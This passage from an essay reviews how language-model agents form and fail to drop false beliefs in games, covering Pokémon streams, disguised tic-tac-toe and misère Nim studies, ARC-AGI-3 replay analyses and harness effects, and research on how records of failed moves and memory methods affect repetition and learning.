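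The first run took 813 hours and the second 406.5. The whole difference can't be attributed to the instruction, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, while Zhang was still building the harness during the first. His page also describes the critic's walkthroughs from training data during the second run. If the critic had no newcomer instruction, it could have reintroduced the memories that the player was supposed to ignore.

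Supplying correct facts is an alternative to suppressing wrong ones. *PokeLLMon* (2024), an early battle-playing agent, did this for the table of which attack types work well against which Pokémon types. When its developers tested language models on all 324 pairings, GPT-4 was right on 84.0%, but it recognised only 37 of the 51 in which an attack does double damage. The agent therefore looked up such facts from an outside source, and it also received feedback from earlier turns of the battle. Zhang considered giving Gemini an external walkthrough, which would presumably have settled the question of the Tea, but decided against it to keep the test fair.

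### Claude, GPT-5 and later runs

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs a similar stream in which Claude plays Pokémon Red and can take notes. People who followed its 2025 runs noticed that while Claude was stuck, it wrote many notes about its wrong ideas, which encouraged it to try them again. Once it found the solution, the problem looked easy, and it might write only one note about it or none.

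A hobbyist who adapted Hershey's harness had similar trouble with map labels. The model could attach permanent labels to places, which helped it find doors again, but an occasional wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions. Adding a critic helped on balance, although the critic sometimes repeated a false belief from the main conversation.

These runs don't show which model is best at discarding false beliefs. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that the two streams ran under different conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 also finished a Pokémon game in 2025, in 6,470 steps, but harnesses count steps differently. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang later raced the two models in his own harness. This removed the difference in harness, but finishing times still depend on navigation, battle skill and memory. Small board games make it easier to isolate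 the effect of memory, because a program can work out the best move in every position.

### The same game in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine language models on tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions of it. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them. A model's score is the share of its moves that a perfect player could have chosen, excluding positions where every legal move is equally good.

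The mildest disguise only changed the symbols and left out the game's name. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

The third version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. The fourth is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, where each jump length can be claimed only once.

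The researchers also counted how often a summary of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table shows five of the nine models. Each cell gives the percentage of best moves, with the percentage of summaries that named tic-tac-toe in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary game | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (99.3) | 100 (82.7) | 100 (97.8) |
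| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 (58.0) | 99.5 (43.5) | 99.1 (71.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 (92.2) | 99.1 (25.6) | 70.3 (18.9) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9 | 100 (99.6) | 98.6 (63.3) | 72.1 (43.5) |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 (93.1) | 78.5 (42.4) | 84.4 (48.2) |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged. This is fair for the strongest models, but two of the smaller ones lost more than 20 percentage points on the river story, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS lost about ten on the version with a total of 30. The models also used more tokens when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the river story. No model did worse with a total of 15 than in the ordinary game, perhaps because that puzzle is also well known.

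The researchers argue that faulty recall can't explain all the remaining mistakes. If it did, models should play worse when they no longer recognise the game, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its summaries for the version with a total of 30 and still chose a best move 99.1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model may recognise a game without naming it. Recognition is also a poor explanation for the same model's results on the river story, where it named the game only slightly less often but scored almost 29 points lower. The difficulty may lie in translating the story into a position.

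Memory may still matter when an opponent plays unusually. GPT-OSS drew 80 of its ordinary games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against one that sometimes made mistakes. Most of the difference came from illegal or unreadable moves, which rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent led the model into positions that are rare in its training data.

### When the remembered move loses

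Disguising a game leaves its game tree intact, so every position has the same possible continuations and results as before. A model that recognises the game can therefore translate the position, recall the right move and translate it back. A model that works out its move from the stated rules will reach the same answer, so we can't tell from a high score which method the model used.

If a player holds 2 and 7 and 6 is still free, taking 6 makes 15 and wins the disguised game, just as completing the top row wins tic-tac-toe. If the goal is inverted, as in Misère Hex, whoever makes 15 loses, so the player should avoid taking 6. Recognising tic-tac-toe helps a model in the first game but misleads it in the second, so the second tests whether the model can play without relying on the game it remembers.

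In an early experiment of this kind, in 2023, Wu and colleagues altered the starting position in chess, for instance by swapping the knights and bishops, and asked language models whether sequences of opening moves were legal. The models did much worse than with the normal starting position. The experiment did not test whether they could find good moves, and the models are now several generations old.

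Rada and Lisý's experiments with Nim provide some newer evidence, although they weren't designed for this purpose. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles. In ordinary Nim, whoever takes the last stone wins. The researchers used the misère form, in which that player loses, and started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. (Their disguised version called "Inverse Nim" has players add stones instead of removing them and doesn't invert the aim.)

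Ordinary and misère Nim have the same best strategy until only one pile has more than one stone. With piles of 1, 1 and 3, a player of ordinary Nim should remove the whole pile of 3. The opponent then takes one of the two remaining stones, and the player takes the last and wins. In misère Nim, the same move loses because whoever takes the last stone loses. The player should instead remove two stones from the pile of 3, leaving three single stones, so that the opponent has to take the last one.

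This reversal happens in every such position, because a player must leave an even number of single stones to win ordinary Nim and an odd number to win misère Nim. A model that beats a perfect opponent always has to make this choice, so every such win includes a turn where the best move in ordinary Nim would have lost. A model could beat the perfect opponent only in the 50 games in which it moved second. Six of the nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, won all 50.

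Those six models evidently didn't apply the strategy for ordinary Nim by mistake. But misère Nim is also well known, so they may have memorized the correct strategy for it, and the study has no results for ordinary Nim to compare. They chose the right one of two familiar versions, which Gemini failed to do with the Tea even though its instructions named the game as Pokémon Blue. However, the rules of Nim, including who loses, fit into a short prompt, while Gemini's instructions aren't reported to have included what the guard wanted.

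### Notes that can drop an old rule

An agent whose weights can't change needs a way to discard notes that no longer work. A false goal in Gemini's notes could stay until the agent happened to remove it, whereas Rada and Lisý's system, REAPER, replaces its list of rules on a schedule. After each game, a language model reviews every move and judges whether it was sound and whether it affected the result, so a good move in a lost game isn't recorded as a mistake. After every 20 practice games, the system writes a new list of about 20 general rules from the old list and the latest reviews, merging overlapping rules and removing those that new evidence contradicts.

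GPT-5 nano played ordinary tic-tac-toe with REAPER, using a medium setting for how much it reasons before each move. After 100 practice games, it drew 86.8% of its games against the perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. With a simpler memory that labelled every move by the game's final result, it drew 81.8%. Both figures are averages over ten runs. The model also wrote fewer tokens per move with REAPER than without any memory.

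The rules of tic-tac-toe didn't change, so the experiment doesn't show how REAPER would handle a rule that had become false. Inverting the win condition after the practice games would test this. The list would probably contain advice to complete three in a row, and the number of games lost before that advice disappeared would measure how quickly REAPER unlearned its notes. The model would still have its own memory of tic-tac-toe, and could use it to add the advice back to the list.

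## ARC-AGI-3: language models that mistake a new game for a familiar one

Gemini searched for the Tea because it remembered a different version of the game it was playing. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no other versions. Their designers made them by hand and tried to avoid any likeness to existing games, so a language model can't simply recall the rules. But its memory can still mislead it if it mistakes an unfamiliar game for one it knows.

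### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of 135 games, of which 25 are public. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A language model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

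The designers wanted players to need only very basic knowledge: that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level it completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

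where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who completed that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. (An agent that takes fewer gets a small bonus.) Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on, so an agent that wins only the first of six levels can score at most 1/21, or 4.8%, for the game. Official runs also stop an agent that has used five times the human median on a level.

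Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to people as a group. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%.

### Breakout where there was none

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines 160 replays of the public games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played. On the semi-private games, a hidden set for testing commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

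GPT-5.5 mistook the public game ls20 for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and scored 0%. ARC Prize describes the game's real mechanic as "key combinations", and random key presses would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. In many replays, ARC Prize found that the model saw something that looked like part of a known game, adopted that game's rules, and then spent its actions testing rules that didn't apply. An agent that believes it is playing Breakout has reason to look for a ball and move underneath it. If nothing bounces, it learns that one object isn't the ball, but very little about the real goal.

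The models also mistook unrelated games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and CoinRun. In cd82, the player copies a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. GPT-5.5 compared this to falling sand and to Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

Like the belief in the Tea, these analogies are inherited regularities but not shortcuts. Comparing a new game with old ones is also not a mistake in itself. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple video game and then altered versions that hid different visual cues. People took about two minutes to finish the original, but more than twenty when some of the cues were hidden. General expectations proved especially important, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike. Such expectations still hold in ARC-AGI-3, and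 an agent that gave them up would probably do worse.

Treating a new game as Breakout is a problem because the agent assumes a paddle, a ball, bricks and a goal all at once, and a test that disproves one of these assumptions doesn't disprove the others. "This object may bounce" is also borrowed from other games, but the agent can test it in a few moves and drop it without giving up anything else.

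### Winning a level for the wrong reason

The screen in ka59 shows two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 read this layout correctly and won the first level in 37 actions, but it believed that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize mentions that the player can switch to the second character, so the click probably changes which character the player controls. Switching control to a character elsewhere on the grid could easily look like teleporting.

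Opus could pass the first level even with a plan based on this mistake. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus changed its theory of what clicking did to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

This false theory is closer to a shortcut than the Breakout analogy is. It predicted success on level 1 but was not the reason for it, and the same was true of "go right" in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent acquired its habit over 200 million training steps, while Opus formed its theory in 37 actions with no change to its weights. In both cases the reward confirmed everything the agent had been doing, including its mistakes.

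ARC Prize concludes that an agent should check why it won before it carries a theory to the next level. In ka59, one click on an empty cell might have been enough. The character should appear in that cell if clicking teleports it, and stay where it is if clicking only selects a character. The scoring rule counts every action, but using 38 actions instead of 37 lowers the level score by only about 5% of its value.

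A second example fits this explanation less well, because Opus's failure can be explained without a misconception from level 1. In ar25, Opus understood by its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and it won level 1 with a correct theory. On level 2 it discovered the new element, a mirror axis that can move, but only at step 227. It then began inventing rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

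The models sometimes went wrong without an earlier win or a familiar game to mislead them. Most commonly in the replays, a model correctly identified what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In cd82, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another dipped it, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target.

### One model settled too soon, the other never settled

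Opus 4.7 was better at discovering how things worked over a few moves, but it tended to adopt a single theory early and act on it with confidence. In another game, cn04, it found the correct method at step 23, which was to rotate a piece and then place it. By step 60 it was pursuing a different goal and mistaking the top row of the screen for a progress display.

GPT-5.5 raised more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it rarely turned it into a plan. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it identified the two targets and the switchable second character but never committed to that reading.

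According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all. Opus resembled the greedy corridor agent, which never tries the alternative, and needed to test its theory against another. GPT-5.5 was already exploring and needed to act on what it had found. A general instruction to consider more explanations might therefore have helped Opus but hindered GPT-5.5.

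### How much weight the replays can bear

ARC Prize first wrote down a correct strategy for each game. Codex and Claude Code, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then compared the models' reasoning with these strategies and looked for recurring failures, and people checked the findings by hand. Language models from the same two companies therefore did the first reading, and a person who checks the patterns they report may not notice one they missed. The examples show that false analogies occurred, but ARC Prize doesn't report how many of the 160 replays they spoiled.

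The evidence about GPT-5.5 has another weakness. The model did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate "analysis mode" designed to make it describe how it understood the game. A model that has to describe an unfamiliar screen may well name familiar games, so this mode could have caused some of GPT-5.5's switching between genres. The Opus runs did not use it. The 0.43% result is unaffected because it comes from the ordinary test.

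GPT-5.5's habit of reopening settled questions may also have come partly from the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. OpenAI observed this with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this explanation depends on GPT-5.5 having played under the same conditions.

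### From under 1% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and wins in five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's memory features. For Astra, this meant keeping its private reasoning between actions and summarising the record when it grew long.

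| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

All these scores are for the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. No later model appears to have a published ARC-AGI-3 score yet.

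### Did the false analogies become rarer?

A model might win more games because it stopped mistaking new games for Breakout, because it dropped such ideas sooner, or because it got better at planning once it had the right rules. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have to check the replays for each one, and ARC Prize's notes on the newer models mostly describe other things.

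According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 treated a game as a set of objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. Opus 4.8 did well on early levels but "still committed to a wrong sub-goal", so reading the screen better evidently did not stop it from settling on a false theory.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra recorded positions, lengths and planned moves in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Notes like this don't name any familiar game, which is encouraging, but ARC Prize chose them to illustrate the shorthand, so they may not be typical.

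With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so it can't have spent many actions on false theories. It may still have formed false theories and rejected them in its reasoning before acting. ARC Prize can't see that reasoning with this harness, so the runs with the best scores are the hardest to check for false analogies.

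A useful study would run every model on the same public games with the same harness, and record each time a model named the wrong game. It would then count how many contrary observations the model made before it gave up each wrong guess.

### Correcting a belief while the weights stay fixed

As in Pokémon, the model can correct itself during play only through the text it reads. When a test refutes the theory that a click teleports the character, the model can drop the theory only if the refutation appears in that text, stays there, and outweighs whatever made the theory attractive.

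The official harness made the second of these difficult as well. OpenAI reports that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 screens. If the same limit applied when Opus 4.7 played ka59, its observations from the 37 actions on level 1 would have begun to disappear soon after level 2 started. The model could still have kept its theory of the click by copying it forward in its notes.

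When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it reports no separate score for each change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. But ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same effect. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting.

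A longer memory also preserves mistakes, as the Pokémon runs showed, but in these games the benefit clearly outweighed that harm. Better software doesn't help in every game. In early tests, a harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of a fourth game, tr87, but left it at 0% in another, bp35.

### When the record of a failure makes it more likely

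It seems safe to assume that writing down a failed move discourages a model from trying it again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested this on eight small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. He measured how likely a model was to make a particular bad move before and after the record of a failed attempt entered its text:

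G = ln(probability before) − ln(probability after).

A positive G means that the record of a failed move made the model less likely to repeat it. The average G was −1.38 per token of the move. Since e^1.38 is about 4, the probability of a one-token move would rise from 1% to about 4% after the model read that the move had failed.

Gumaan then replaced the failure message with a neutral "Move received." Having the move in the text still raised its log-probability by 1.34, and saying that it had failed changed this by only another 0.04. The models were mostly copying the move, since a string of characters that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again.

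The effect appeared for illegal moves, such as dropping a disc into a full column, but not for legal moves that lose. Only four of the eight models showed it clearly, and one, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the opposite effect. Much of the average comes from one model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had a G of −5.45.

The effect of the record also depends on whether the model was already inclined to make the move. Most of the test moves were made by altering a correct move, so many were moves the model would never have chosen. Those became more likely after the record, and the models produced 22% of them when they always picked the most likely token. Moves that a model was already about to make became less likely, as a designer would want, but the models still repeated 38% of them. The 38% figure is more relevant to an agent stuck on its own idea.

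Telling the models not to repeat a failed move had no effect. Deleting the attempt and asking again led to the most repetition, because the model then received the same text that had led to the mistake. Describing the failure without naming the move eliminated most of the repetition on average, though not for every model. Blocking the exact move prevented repeats, but the models then made other illegal moves.

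Gumaan could not test even a model with 7 billion weights, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 behaved in the same way. Training can also reduce the effect. In the OLMo 2 family of models, it was present before any instruction training, and most of it disappeared when the models were trained to prefer better answers to worse ones. Still, the study gives a possible reason why the Claude agent in Pokémon kept returning to wrong ideas that filled its notes.

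### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how agents handle their first encounter with a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents play the same game five or ten times and measures how much they improve, again with fixed weights. It has 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them counterintuitive. In one game, agents get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same.

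Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1. Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most from early to late attempts, by 25.2 points. GPT-5 mini averaged 22.3 and improved by 9.2 points.

Li and colleagues found in the game logs that models treated contrary evidence differently. Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested their idea of the rules and revised it when a result didn't fit. Weaker models sometimes repeated an action after it had stopped working, or changed several things at once and couldn't tell which had mattered. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 mini in one run kept choosing by position on the menu, whatever the king had accepted or refused. The logs are more direct evidence than scores of whether a model corrects its mistakes, though the games Li and colleagues used are not those in ARC-AGI-3.

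The researchers also report that the best human players outperform the best agents. The top human result had a higher peak score than Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1) but a lower average over all attempts (53.5). The average peak of the top three human results was 79.1, also below Opus 5.5's peak. The comparison already favours people, because the researchers chose these players by their peak scores.

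The most useful comparison for unlearning is about what an agent carries from one attempt to the next. Each cell in the table gives the average score, then the improvement from early to late attempts.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9, +0.3 | 36.6, −5.1 |
| Complete records of play | 48.0, +16.9 | 48.2, +11.4 |
| Lessons it wrote after each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4, +14.8 | 48.8, +11.6 |
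| Reasoning lessons from wins and losses (ReasoningBank) | 40.1, +8.3 | 45.3, +12.3 |
| A rewritten prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 48.0, +1.8 | 51.3, +9.4 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts only (AWM) | 37.0, +4.8 | 37.8, +0.7 |

Li and colleagues argue that complete records can be better than summaries because the original evidence remains available when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. The results for Kimi K3 support this, but those for Opus 5 don't clearly do so, since EvoTest had the higher average and three methods improved by about the same amount. Differences of a few points mean little here, because Opus 5 fell by 5.1 points even when it kept nothing and had no way to learn between attempts.

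Summaries of past attempts can do harm. In one logged game about combining ingredients into gems, a single combination failed, and EvoTest added a rule to Opus 5's prompt to avoid many others, including one that would have succeeded. The rule gave the agent no reason to try that combination, so it could not discover that the rule was wrong. AWM ignores failed attempts, but learning only from successes can also preserve mistakes. A method that learned this way from Opus 4.7's win on the first level of ka59 would have stored the model's false theory about the click as a procedure.

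Both models did better with OpenCode, a general-purpose harness that lets the model decide during play when to reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 with it and improved by 21.3 points, nearly twice as much as with any of the methods in the table. Kimi K3 averaged 50.2 and improved by 17.1, only slightly more than with complete records. With OpenCode, a model can investigate a surprising result before its next move, while most of the other methods revise lessons only after the attempt ends.
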